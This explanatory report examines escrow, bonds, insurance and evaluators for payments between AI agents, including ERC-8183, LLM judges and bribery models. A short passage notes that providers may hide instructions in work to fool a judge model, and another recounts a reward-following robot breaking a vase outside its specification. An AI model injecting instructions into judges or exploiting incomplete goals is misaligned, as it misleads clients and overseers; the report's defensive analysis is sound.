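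An agent that needs the tokens may complete the swap even after a small fall in their price. If A gains 3 dollars from having them, a price of 98 still leaves it 1 dollar better off. An agent that has no use for the tokens is a greater danger. *Atomic Swaptions* (2018) warns that the free option may lead agents to negotiate swaps in bad faith.

*Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) reviews several remedies. In many proposals, an agent that fails to complete the swap pays a premium to the other side. In the example, a premium of 2 dollars would be enough, since A would lose 2 dollars whether it bought the tokens at 98 or walked away. Liu proposed that the agent with the option pay a nonrefundable price for it at the start. A fair price here would be 1 dollar.

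Robinson suggested splitting the trade into very small swaps. If A and B swap 1 dollar at a time, B risks only the change in price on the current dollar, and can stop when the price moves against it. But *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025) notes that a swap between blockchains currently needs at least four transactions, so 100 small swaps would need at least 400. Those transactions could easily cost more than the 1 dollar the option is worth.

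B can also stall by never locking its tokens, which leaves A's coins stuck for four hours. Mazumdar's own protocol, Quick Swap, makes both agents lock a premium along with their assets. An agent that stalls loses its premium, and an agent that no longer wants the deal can cancel it without waiting for the deadline.

*Atomic Swaptions* turns the option into a product. In a first swap, the buyer pays B a premium and a second swap is set up, which the buyer has, for example, a year to decide whether to complete. The first swap also contains a free option, but its deadline can be short enough that the option is worth almost nothing.

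### Paying for a file that passes a test

An agent that sells a file has a different problem. Suppose a buyer will pay 100 dollars for a delivery route that visits 200 addresses in under 900 kilometres. Such a route may be hard to find, but anyone can check one quickly. The buyer wants to check the route before it pays, but once it has seen the route it has no need to pay.

A zero-knowledge contingent payment solves this by combining a hash time-locked contract with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

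1. The seller encrypts the route with a random key and calculates the key's hash.
2. It sends the buyer the encrypted route, the hash and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the key behind this hash will decrypt the message, and that the result is a route that visits all 200 addresses in under 900 kilometres.
3. The buyer checks the proof and locks 100 dollars in a contract that will pay the seller if it presents the key before a deadline.
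4. The seller presents the key and collects the money. This makes the key public, so the buyer can decrypt the route.

If the seller never presents the key, the buyer gets its money back after the deadline and has only an unreadable file. If the buyer never locks the money, the seller keeps its key secret and loses only the work of making the proof. That work can be considerable, because proving that a file passes a test usually takes much more computing than running the test.

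The seller now has the free option, because it can wait until the deadline before deciding whether to reveal the key. It might wait if another buyer were about to offer more for the route. A short deadline limits the problem.

The buyer can be sure only that the file passes the test. Pagnia and colleagues describe a buyer that wants a text on some subject and tests for a list of keywords. A seller that knows the list can pass by stringing the words together in a worthless text. For works of art and other goods that people judge by looking, *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* considers sellers that keep the original private and publish a lower-quality preview.

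### Safekeeping and work that software can't check

None of these methods helps A to leave 100 dollars with B for a month. They reduce how much one side has at risk, or for how long, but a custodian is supposed to hold the whole amount for the whole time. If A deposited 1 dollar at a time, it would have to look after the other 99 itself.

A could divide the money among 100 custodians. Each would hold 1 dollar and earn 2 cents a month, so the deposit would still be 50 times the fee and each custodian would still need a δ of 0.98 to stay honest. But dividing the money would protect A from losing all of it to one thief, as long as the custodians don't secretly belong to the same operator.

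Fair exchange and contingent payment also need a precise test of what each side delivers. Software can easily check a payment, a signature or the length of a route. Pagnia and colleagues point out that a promise of "high performance" is too vague for a formal check, and that a complete description of a product is often impossible or very expensive to write. Much of the work that agents sell, such as market research or legal advice, is similarly hard to specify, so the buyer and seller may need an evaluator to decide whether an escrow should pay out.

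## How does an escrow contract work, and who decides when it pays out?

A smart contract can hold a payment so that neither the buyer nor the seller can take it early. But it can't judge whether a market report, for example, is worth the money, so that decision has to come from outside the contract. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for this kind of escrow on Ethereum. A client pays for a job, a provider does the work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money. The evaluator is a blockchain address, which may belong to a person, an AI agent or another smart contract.

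### From order to payment

Suppose a client orders a market report for 100 dollars. It creates a job with a description, an expiry date and an evaluator, which it can't replace later. The job starts in a state called Open and can then change in these ways:

| Change of state | Who can trigger it | What happens to the 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Open to Funded | The client, once the job has a price and a provider | They move from the client into the contract |
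| Open to Rejected | The client | They never leave the client |
| Funded to Submitted | The provider | They stay in the contract |
| Funded to Rejected | The evaluator | They go back to the client |
| Submitted to Completed | The evaluator | They go to the provider, minus any platform fee |
| Submitted to Rejected | The evaluator | They go back to the client |
| Funded or Submitted to Expired | Normally anyone, after the expiry date | They go back to the client |

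Once the job is funded, the client can't withdraw the money on its own, so the provider can start work knowing that the 100 dollars are in escrow. To submit the report, the provider records a short reference to it, such as a hash of the file, on the blockchain. The report itself can be stored elsewhere.

The Completed, Rejected and Expired states are all final, and there is no appeal. If the evaluator rejects a report that needs one small correction, the client has to create a new job. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread, a developer contrasted this with Alkahest, an escrow system in which a provider can try again until the deadline.

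### Use so far

The standard dates from February 2026 and was still a draft in late November. It builds on an earlier escrow system from Virtuals, a platform for AI agents. In April, *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described the standard's use on public blockchains as limited and tied to Virtuals' own platform. According to the site Own Your Mind, Virtuals reported 1.77 million completed jobs by February, but those jobs went through the earlier system.

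Other companies have announced plans to use or extend the standard. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* quotes a March announcement from World Chain, a blockchain that gives priority to verified humans. In *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce*, the cryptocurrency company OKX promised to help write the standard and add payment in stages. The November draft still lists only the four original authors, and its contract still pays out the whole sum at once. In May, a developer in the discussion thread described a version with a registry of evaluators, but it ran on a test network and had not yet been audited.

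### How a provider can do the work and not get paid

The client may name itself as the evaluator. It can then read the report, keep a copy, reject the work and take back the 100 dollars. The escrow proves only that the client had the money. A provider that spends 60 dollars on the report still needs at least a 60 per cent chance of being paid to break even, as it would without an escrow. The client can also hide this arrangement by naming a second address that it controls. The provider can see the address before it starts work, but may not be able to tell who controls it.

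An independent evaluator can cause the same loss by doing nothing. If it has given no verdict by the expiry date, anyone can trigger the refund, even if the provider delivered the report on time. A satisfied client that isn't the evaluator can't release the money itself. It would have to take the refund and pay the provider directly.

The client can also attach a hook, an extra contract that runs before and after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook can block the evaluator's approval until the job expires, but it can't block the refund. Crapis and colleagues designed it this way so that the client can always recover what is in escrow. The provider has no equivalent protection, although the sample code accepts only hooks that an administrator has approved.

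The administrator is also a risk to both sides. In the sample code, it can replace the contract's rules while the contract holds money. It can also raise the fees on jobs that clients have already funded, up to the entire payment. Before using an escrow, an agent should check who holds the administrator's key.

### When the money leaves the escrow

Crapis and colleagues give an example in which a client hires an agent to exchange one kind of token for another. Suppose the client wants to exchange $100 and the fee is $2.

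1. The client creates a job with a hook and records the fee, the amount to exchange and the address that should receive the new tokens.
2. When the client funds the job, the fee goes into escrow, and the hook sends the 100 dollars straight to the provider.
3. The provider makes the exchange and submits the job. It can do this only if it places the new tokens in the hook.
4. If the evaluator approves, the provider gets its fee and the new tokens go to the address the client chose.

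After the second step, the provider holds 100 dollars of the client's money and only 2 dollars are in escrow. The provider is then in the same position as agent B in the running example and faces the same temptation.

| What happens next | Result for the client | Result for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The provider submits and the evaluator approves | It gets the new tokens for a fee of 2 | +2 |
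| The provider never submits | It recovers the fee and loses 100 | +100 |
| The provider submits, but the evaluator rejects the job or gives no verdict before a refund | It recovers the fee and loses 100 | +100 |

The text gives no way to recover the 100 dollars from a provider that never submits, as the refund after expiry covers only the fee. Crapis and colleagues suggest that an expired job could count as a neutral or mildly negative mark on an agent's reputation, for example in the ERC-8004 registries, but this would not return the money. They also advise that only people and agents that understand the risks should use hooks like this one.

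After a rejection, the hook returns the new tokens to the provider, which has already received the client's 100 dollars. The provider therefore gains 98 dollars more from a rejection than from an approval, and an evaluator that spots a problem can't protect the client by rejecting the job.

The provider could instead supply the new tokens from its own funds, and a contract could swap them for the client's money in a single step. Or it could post a 100-dollar deposit before it receives the client's money. Either way, the provider would need its own capital.

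### Tests of wrong, silent and late evaluators

*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard's sample escrow in October on a private copy of Ethereum's software. Each of the four jobs was to calculate a document's hash, which the researchers could check exactly. They ran every job under ten conditions, including ones in which the evaluator approved a wrong answer, rejected a right one, gave no verdict or decided too late.

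The study compared three kinds of evaluator. The first was an ordinary address that could approve or reject anything. The second was a contract that recalculated the hash, but only its operator could call it. The third did the same calculation but let the provider call it too.

| Evaluator | Wrong work paid | Correct work paid | Late cases paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| An address with free choice | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
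| A checking contract that only its operator can call | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| A checking contract that the provider can also call | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The researchers chose the mistakes, so these results are not failure rates for real evaluators. The tests show that the escrow itself stops none of these mistakes. They also show that a perfect check does not guarantee payment for good work if the only party that can run it never does. Letting the provider run the check solved this problem, as long as its request reached the blockchain before the job expired.

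In the late cases, the result with the ordinary address depended on whose transaction came first, because the sample escrow lets an evaluator approve a job after it expires if nobody has claimed the refund yet. A client that wants its money back can therefore request a refund as soon as the job expires, and may get it before a slow evaluator approves the job.

### The evaluator as a custodian

The evaluator never holds the 100 dollars, but it can decide who gets them. It is therefore in much the same position as a custodian, and an attacker may try to bribe or replace it. Mao and colleagues describe four attacks:

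- **Bribery.** The provider secretly pays the evaluator to approve bad work.
- **Sybil evaluators.** An attacker registers many evaluators under different names, so that a marketplace is likely to pick one of them.
- **Collusion.** One party secretly controls both the provider and the evaluator.
- **Substitution.** An attacker sees a marketplace assign an evaluator on the blockchain and gets its own transaction in first, to insert an evaluator it controls.

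The Sybil and substitution attacks matter mainly in marketplaces that choose evaluators from a pool. In the basic version of ERC-8183, the client names the evaluator when it creates the job. This means no stranger chooses the evaluator for the client, but the client and evaluator could collude against the provider.

Mao and colleagues suggest choosing a committee of evaluators at random, making them post bonds, collecting hardware evidence that they are independent, and watching for unusual approval patterns. Random selection would help against substitution, but not much against an attacker that had filled the pool with its own evaluators. Hardware evidence can show which program each evaluator runs, but two operators could run separate programs and still share the profits.

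### When a bribe pays

Suppose a provider submits a worthless report for a job with *W* dollars in escrow. Approval is worth *W* to the provider, so it would pay any bribe up to that amount. The evaluator would accept any bribe larger than *L*, the amount it expects to lose by giving a false verdict. Both can gain from a bribe if

*W* > *L*.

The evaluator's expected loss depends on its bond *b*, the value *F* of the fees it would earn from future jobs, and the probability *q* that someone exposes the false verdict and makes it pay the price. If exposure costs the evaluator its whole bond and all later business,

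*L* = *q*(*b* + *F*).

An evaluator that has no bond and earns 1 dollar a month from one job has future fees worth 49 dollars at δ = 0.98. With a 50 per cent chance of exposure, it expects to lose 24.50 dollars by taking a bribe. The provider could offer 30 dollars for approval of the worthless report and still keep 70. Deterring any bribe up to the full 100-dollar payment would require a bond of at least 151 dollars, which is more than the payment itself. The bond would need to be even larger if the evaluator could easily start again under a new name, since *F* would be close to zero.

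A busier evaluator has more future fees to lose, but providers whose jobs it judges at the same time can pool their bribes. Its future fees should therefore be compared with all the money awaiting its verdict, not just one payment.

Requiring several evaluators to approve makes bribery more expensive. Sun and colleagues show that if the provider needs *t* approvals, each from an evaluator with a separate bond *b*, the bonds deter an attack worth *g* when

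*b* > *g*/(*tq*).

With three evaluators and a 50 per cent chance of a penalty for each false vote, each evaluator needs a bond of about 67 dollars to protect 100 dollars. This assumes that the attackers don't get the forfeited bonds back and that there is a realistic chance of a penalty. It is hard to prove that a favourable opinion of a market report was dishonest, so the chance of a penalty, *q*, may be very small. If it were 5 per cent, each evaluator would need a bond of about 667 dollars.

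The client may also offer a bribe, because if the evaluator rejects a good report, the client recovers 100 dollars and may still have a copy of the report. An evaluator could also demand money for doing its job, as in the model of the medieval law merchant, who could extort money from honest traders. A provider that has already spent 60 dollars would rather pay the evaluator 20 than let the job expire.

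Even an evaluator that takes no bribes may have a reason to be lenient. In the standard's sample code, it earns a fee for approving a job but nothing for rejecting one. Sun and colleagues warn of the opposite bias if a platform punishes wrongful approvals but not wrongful rejections, since the evaluator can then avoid punishment by rejecting jobs.

### Five kinds of judge

The evaluator's address can belong to a contract, which may base its verdict on a calculation, a proof or a vote. An escrow could get its verdict from Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service whose jurors stake tokens on their votes, or from UMA, where a claim stands unless someone challenges it.

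| Judge | What it can judge | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Results that a fixed program can calculate | Blockchain fees, which rise with the amount of data | It tests the wrong thing, or nobody runs it in time |
| Cryptographic proof | Any condition that a program can check | Extra computing, often for the provider | The proof is valid, but the condition is not what the client needs |
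| Language model | Text, code and many other kinds of work | One or more model calls | It misjudges the work or gives no usable answer |
| Staked jurors | Disputes that people can settle from the evidence | Jurors' fees and a wait for the votes | A large token holder controls the vote, or jurors share a mistake |
| Claims open to challenge | Claims that an outsider can check | A bond and a waiting period, plus a vote if there is a dispute | Nobody challenges a false claim, or the voters get it wrong |

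Recomputation is the easiest check to trust, because anyone can repeat the calculation. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the checking contract used 3 to 21 times as much gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, as a simple approval. Those tests used documents of at most 42 kilobytes, so repeating a large computing job on a blockchain could cost more than the original job.

Exact checks can also reject honest work for trivial reasons. Sun and colleagues gave eight language models eight hashing tasks each. The models' tools got all 64 answers right, but nine of the final replies did not follow the required format. The researchers could extract the hash from the surrounding text in all nine, but a strict contract would not have paid for them.

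A cryptographic proof saves the blockchain from repeating the work, but it establishes only the specific claim it covers. It could show that the provider used a particular model to write the market report, even if the report was useless. Hardware attestation can require less computation but has the same limit.

### Language models as judges

Language models can judge work that no formula covers, though their verdicts are much less reliable. Sun and colleagues asked 14 models to grade answers to 120 requests that people had already rated for helpfulness. By the human ratings, 48 answers were good enough and 72 were not. Four models from the Qwen family made these mistakes:

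| Model | Poor answers approved, out of 72 | Good answers not approved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The stricter judges protected clients better but rejected more of the good answers. Qwen3.6 Plus approved only 48 per cent of the good answers. If it judged the market report as strictly, a provider that spent 60 dollars on the work and charged 100 would lose money on average, even if its work was always good. The 2B model approved 92 per cent of the good answers, but also 79 per cent of the poor ones.

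The most capable models may do better. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they measure helpfulness rather than whether an answer meets the terms a client agreed to pay for. GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict on 39 answers, nearly always because it reached the text limit set by the researchers. Under ERC-8183, each of those jobs would have stayed unresolved until the client could claim a refund.

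Adding more judges did little to reduce the number of poor answers approved. Sun and colleagues formed committees of up to seven local models that decided by majority vote, and the typical number of poor answers approved stayed at 44 or 45 out of 72 regardless of committee size. When they required Qwen3.5 9B and a Google model, Gemma 4 E4B, to agree, the pair still approved 17 of the 19 poor answers that Qwen had approved when judging alone. Gemma gave no usable verdict on the other two, so it never rejected a poor answer that Qwen had approved.

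Judges that make the same mistakes add little information. If each pair of judges has a correlation of ρ (rho) between their errors, *n* judges give about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75 independent judges, and no number of extra judges can raise this to 2. A marketplace would gain more from finding judges with different weaknesses than from running more copies of the same model.

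Using models from different companies may not be enough. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread tested a panel of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on 50 clear cases and 50 borderline ones. The models disagreed on one clear case and ten borderline ones, but the OpenAI and DeepSeek models were almost equally strict. The trial didn't measure how often the panel was right.

The provider can also write its report to influence the judge, or hide instructions in the report. A client therefore needs to test a judge model on work from providers trying to fool it, as well as on ordinary samples.

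### Jurors and challengers

Kleros draws jurors at random, in proportion to the tokens they deposit. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker gains no influence by splitting its deposit among many identities. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, while those in the minority can lose part of their deposit. Jurors therefore have an incentive to vote as they expect the others to vote. This encourages careful judgement if they expect the others to judge carefully, but it also encourages them to copy an obvious mistake they expect the others to make.

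A party that loses can pay for an appeal to a larger jury, which makes it harder for an attacker with a minority of the deposits to win by luck. Suppose an attacker owns 30 per cent of deposits and jurors are drawn independently. Its chance of holding a majority is about 22 per cent on a jury of three, 13 per cent with seven jurors and 5 per cent with 15. But if the attacker owns 60 per cent, larger juries help it, raising its chance from about 65 per cent with three jurors to 79 per cent with 15.

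UMA's method settles most claims without judging them. The provider would post a bond and claim that its report meets the order. If nobody disputed the claim within a set period, the escrow would pay. A challenger could post its own bond and send the question to a vote of UMA token holders. The loser would forfeit its bond.

This is cheap when most claims are true, but somebody must still check them. Suppose a successful challenge earns 50 dollars and checking a claim costs 1 dollar. An outsider profits from checking only if more than one claim in 50 is false, so a small amount of fraud can go uncaught. The client has a stronger reason to check because it could lose its own 100 dollars, but to challenge a claim it must be online during the challenge period and have enough money for a bond.

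### When nobody gives a verdict

Any escrow needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds, and that rule determines which side bears the risk. ERC-8183 returns the money to the client, so the provider depends on the evaluator acting promptly. A system like UMA's pays the provider unless someone objects, so the client has to watch for bad work. One developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion favoured payment by default, arguing that disputes should be rare in a healthy market.

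*VCAP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a third rule. A marketplace holds the client's money while a verifier checks the work and signs a verdict. If the verifier has not answered within a set time, normally 30 minutes, the money stays in escrow until a person decides. Neither side wins automatically, but both may have to wait because the proposal sets no deadline for the human reviewer.

Stone recognises that a marketplace has a conflict of interest if it also runs the verifier, and recommends letting the client and provider choose an independent one together. The signed verdict would show who made the decision and what evidence the verifier recorded, but not whether the decision was right. The proposal also includes a setting that lets a provider ask to skip the automated check and vouch for its own work. A client would want the marketplace to ignore that request unless both sides had agreed to it.

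VCAP is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The September 2026 version is an individual proposal that may change before it expires in March 2027.

### Exact enforcement of the wrong terms

Even an honest evaluator that never makes a mistake can apply only the terms it is given. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything, and writing down and checking every detail would cost too much.

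*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares incomplete contracts to the goals that designers give AI systems. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot may knock it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker with a similar pay agreement would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer wouldn't want it broken and that law and custom add unwritten duties to the job.

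An escrow contract has no such background knowledge. In the earlier example, a client offers 100 dollars for a delivery route that visits 200 addresses in under 900 kilometres. Suppose the provider submits a route of 880 kilometres that relies on a bridge too weak for the client's lorries. A contract that checks only the addresses and the distance will pay, and a cryptographic proof that the route meets both conditions will be valid. The client can add a rule about bridges next time, but the next route may rely on a ferry that doesn't run on Sundays or a street that bans deliveries at night. Proof-Carrying Contracts have the same weakness.

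The client could instead ask for "a route our drivers can use" and let an evaluator decide what that means. A sensible evaluator would reject the route with the weak bridge, so vague terms leave less room for loopholes than precise ones. But they also give the evaluator more power. A client that no longer wanted the route could use the vague wording to argue that a good one was unusable, and it would be harder to prove that a bribed evaluator had lied.

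The client and provider can combine the two approaches. Alkahest allows an escrow to require several conditions, so a program could check the distance and the addresses while a person or model judged whether the route was practical. The provider would know most of the test in advance. A bribed evaluator could not approve a route that failed the fixed checks, but it could still reject a good route or fail to give a verdict.

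People who sign incomplete contracts can often renegotiate when something unexpected happens. ERC-8183 leaves little room for this after the provider submits its work, because the evaluator can only approve or reject the whole job. If the client finds the weak bridge a day after approval, the provider already has the full 100 dollars, and the escrow has no money left to cover the mistake.

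## Can collateral or insurance cover what a custodian could take?

An escrow can refund only the money it still holds. If the money has to go to the custodian, the depositor needs another source of repayment. The custodian can post a bond, or an insurer can promise to cover the loss.

### How large the bond must be

Suppose B posts a bond *b* and gets it back at the end of the month if it returns A's deposit. Honesty is then worth the bond plus the stream of present and future fees, *f*/(1 − δ), while theft is worth *V*. Honesty pays if

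*b* ≥ *V* − *f*/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.95, the fees are worth 40 dollars, so B needs a bond of at least 60 dollars. At δ = 0.98, B needs no bond. If there is no business after the first deal, the bond must be at least 98 dollars.

A rarely knows B's δ, and a 60-dollar bond won't stop a custodian that plans to steal 100 dollars and vanish after one month. Unless A has good evidence about B's future business, it should ask for the full 98 dollars.

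The terms of the bond matter too. If B loses the bond only when A can prove theft, and A can prove only half of all thefts, the minimum bond at δ = 0.95 rises from 60 dollars to 158. A simpler rule is that B loses the bond whenever the deposit fails to come back, whatever the reason. An honest B then also loses the bond when an attacker robs it, and will want a higher fee for that risk.

If the forfeited bond goes to A, it also compensates A. With a 60-dollar bond, A loses 40 dollars instead of 100 when B fails, so it needs only a 93 per cent chance of getting its deposit back instead of 97 per cent.

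### What the bond costs

B can't use the bond money while it is locked up. If B could earn 0.5 per cent a month elsewhere, a 60-dollar bond costs it 30 cents a month. That cost makes B's later fees worth less, so the bond has to rise to about 66 dollars to keep B honest.

The cost could be much higher if B is short of cash. Suppose its δ is 0.95 only because it values a dollar next month at 95 cents today. Locking up 60 dollars for a month then costs B about 3 dollars, which is more than its fee, so it will turn the deal down. Bonds are better suited to custodians whose low δ comes from the chance that they will soon close.

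A bond of nearly 100 dollars protects A even if B, the custodian, has no future business, but B must then have almost as much money of its own as it holds for others. To hold 100 dollars for each of 1,000 depositors, B would need 98,000 dollars in bonds.

Somebody must also hold the bond. If A holds it, A can keep it and falsely claim that the deposit never came back. A smart contract could hold the bond, but then the contract could also hold A's deposit directly. Bonds are therefore most useful when the custodian has to spend or trade with the deposit, or when it holds something that a contract can't, such as a password.

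### Hostages

Bonds are a modern form of giving hostages. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, cite Julius Caesar's account of the Belgic tribes, which exchanged hostages when they allied against Rome. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business and distinguished credible commitments, which parties exchange to protect a relationship, from credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

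A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it and useless to the party that holds it, so the holder has no reason to keep it. B's reputation could be such a hostage if B could not transfer it and A could only destroy it. But a hostage that is useless to A can't compensate A for its loss, and A might still threaten to destroy it unless B paid.

### When both sides post a deposit

The documentation of Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, contains an example called Safe Remote Purchase. For an item priced at 100 dollars, the seller locks 200 dollars in a contract. The buyer also locks 200, half as payment and half as a deposit. All the money stays locked until the buyer confirms that the item has arrived. The buyer then gets 100 dollars back and the seller gets 300.

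Both sides have a reason to finish, because the seller gets nothing until the buyer confirms and the buyer can't recover its deposit without confirming. But according to *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021), a buyer that receives the item and stays silent loses a deposit equal to the price, while the seller loses three times the price. The buyer could therefore demand, say, 150 dollars from the seller in return for confirming. According to the Solidity documentation, the contract does not solve this problem. Vyper's *Safe Remote Purchases*, a version in another language, carries a warning against production use without thorough review and testing.

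*Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) analyses a similar contract. The buyer locks 200 dollars and the seller 100. Each then reports to the contract whether the item arrived, and if they disagree, the contract destroys all 300 dollars. The table shows each side's gain or loss in money, excluding the item.

| | Seller reports delivery | Seller reports no delivery |
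|---|---|---|
| **Buyer reports delivery** | Buyer −100, seller +100 | Buyer −200, seller −100 |
| **Buyer reports no delivery** | Buyer −200, seller −100 | Both 0 |

If both sides reported at once, each would do best to tell the truth when it expected the other to do the same, as supporters of these contracts argue. But on a blockchain, one report arrives first and the other side can see it. A seller can send nothing, report delivery and wait. The buyer then loses 100 dollars by confirming the false report and 200 by telling the truth. The buyer can do the same to the seller after a real delivery by reporting first that nothing came.

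Hiding the reports until both parties have submitted them doesn't help, because an extortionist wants the other side to know what it has reported. In Goharshady's example, the seller locks ten times the price in a second contract, which returns the money only if the seller's hidden report is "delivered". The buyer can see that the seller would never forfeit that money by reporting anything else. Goharshady extends this method to prove that in any escrow between only two parties for physical goods, the seller can extort a buyer that cares only about its own money.

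The buyer could escape by using a third party, or by being willing to lose 100 dollars to punish the seller. An AI agent might show that it is willing by publishing code that never confirms a delivery it hasn't received. But the seller could publish its own commitment, so the advantage may go to whichever agent commits first.

### A contract that can check the goods

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari avoid part of this problem by limiting their contract to digital goods with a known hash. Suppose a file costs 100 dollars and is worth 130 to the buyer, and each side posts a 20-dollar deposit. The seller sends the encrypted file with a digital signature. If the buyer complains, it must submit the signed file, and the contract compares the file's hash with the agreed one.

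| What the seller sends | What the buyer does | Seller's result | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right file | Accepts | +100 | +30 |
| The right file | Complains anyway | +100 | +10 |
| The right file | Never replies | −20 | +10 |
| The wrong file, signed | Complains | −20 | 0 |
| Unreadable data | Complains | −20 | −120 |
| Unreadable data | Accepts | +100 | −100 |

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that honesty by both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, provided both deposits are greater than zero. However, their list of the buyer's options omits the last row, which follows from the contract's rules. The contract has no way to determine which side produced unreadable data, so after a complaint it destroys both deposits and the payment. A buyer that receives such data therefore loses less by accepting it than by complaining. Larger deposits, which they recommend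 as a stronger deterrent, would increase the buyer's loss from complaining. With deposits of 200 dollars, complaining would cost the buyer 300 dollars, while accepting would still cost 100.

The paper also assumes that neither side would lose money just to harm the other, which a hijacked agent might do.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

A custodian has to fund a bond with its own money, but an insurer can spread losses across many customers. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this called the Agentic Risk Standard. For a job such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee, so an escrow is enough. If the agent needs the user's money before it can start, the standard adds an underwriter, a party that accepts the risk of loss for a price.

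In the paper's example, a user wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars.

1. The user's assistant offers another agent a fee of 50 cents. The agent asks for 2 dollars, and both sides sign the final terms.
2. The assistant locks the 2-dollar fee in escrow.
3. The agent asks an underwriter to cover the 10 dollars. The underwriter quotes a premium of 20 cents and asks the agent for 1 dollar of collateral.
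4. The user pays the premium and the agent locks the collateral. If either refuses, the job can continue only if the user explicitly accepts the whole risk.
5. The assistant approves the release of the 10 dollars, together with either the user or the underwriter.
6. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
7. An evaluator compares the result with the signed terms. If the job succeeded, the agent gets its fee and collateral. If it failed, the user gets the fee back and can claim for a covered loss, up to the policy's limit. The agent may lose its collateral.

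The collateral covers only a tenth of the money at risk, so the underwriter could lose the other 9 dollars. A 20-cent premium covers the expected loss only if the chance of failure is below about 2.2 per cent.

Insurance is also a delayed exchange, because the user pays the premium first and must trust the underwriter to pay a claim later. The standard allows the underwriter to lock up reserves for automatic payment, but doesn't require it.

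### A premium for A's deposit

Suppose B has a 1 per cent chance of losing A's 100 dollars in any month. The fair monthly premium is the average loss, 1 dollar. An underwriter that adds 20 per cent for costs and profit would charge 1.20 dollars. If B posts a 60-dollar bond, the underwriter has 40 dollars at risk and can charge 48 cents.

Without insurance or a bond, A gains an average of 1.97 dollars a month. With the 1.20-dollar policy, it gains an average of 1.77 dollars, 20 cents less, but no longer risks losing 100 dollars.

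Insurance can't make an unreliable custodian worth using. At a 20 per cent margin, A's average gain disappears once the chance of loss reaches about 2.4 per cent with insurance, compared with 2.9 per cent without it. A cautious depositor may still prefer to insure, but the custodian must then be slightly more reliable for A to gain on average.

### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested their standard with 5,000 simulated jobs. Half involved less than about 55 dollars, but a few were much larger. The average chance of failure was 15 per cent. Users bought cover if it cost less than the loss they estimated from a noisy sample of the agent's past work. Agents agreed to post collateral 90 per cent of the time when the amount was tiny and 10 per cent when it equalled the money at risk. If an agent refused, the user went ahead without cover half the time.

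When the underwriter judged risks perfectly and charged the fair premium, users covered 44.6 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter finished 1,412 dollars in debt. A fair premium only breaks even on average, so an unlucky run can bankrupt an underwriter that has no reserves. When the underwriter added a 10 per cent margin, it finished 3,419 dollars ahead. When it doubled the premium, users covered only 12.6 per cent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 per cent.

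Misjudging risk was far more expensive. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risk offered cover for free, which users took for 82 per cent of jobs, and it ended up 67,483 dollars in debt. High demand for an insurer's policies may therefore mean only that it is charging too little.

Hua and colleagues chose the failure rates and each party's behaviour, so these figures illustrate how the rules interact but don't predict real losses. In the simulation, one agent's failure never made another agent more likely to fail, and no agent became careless because it had insurance.

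### Carelessness and false claims

Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose B can spend 1 dollar a month on security that lowers the monthly chance of a successful attack from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If B would lose a 60-dollar bond in an attack, the security saves it an average of 1.20 dollars a month, so it is worth buying. With a 40-dollar bond, the security saves only 80 cents a month, so B is better off without it unless an attack would also lose B enough future fees.

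The underwriter covers the other 60 dollars. If it assumed that B would buy the security, it charged 72 cents, but its claims now average 1.80 dollars a month. It could make the security a condition of cover and use remote attestation to check that some of it is in place.

A and B may also secretly belong to the same person, who could deposit 100 dollars with B, report it stolen and claim on the policy. After losing the 40-dollar bond and paying the premium, the fraudster would make about 59 dollars and could repeat the fraud under new names. An underwriter that can't identify its customers therefore needs collateral for almost the full amount, which removes the main advantage of insurance. It can accept less from a custodian whose operator it can find and sue.

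### Many custodians with the same model

Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 custodians for 100 dollars each and charges 1.20 dollars a month per policy. If each custodian independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given month, about ten fail in a typical month, and the underwriter pays about 1,000 dollars in claims and collects 1,200 in premiums. More than 20 would fail in fewer than one month out of 500, so a small reserve is enough.

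Now suppose all 1,000 use the same language model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each month that someone finds an attack that works on all of them. The average loss is still 1,000 dollars a month, but it comes as a single loss of 100,000. The underwriter would need 84 months of premiums to pay for it, and there is about a 57 per cent chance that the attack comes before then.

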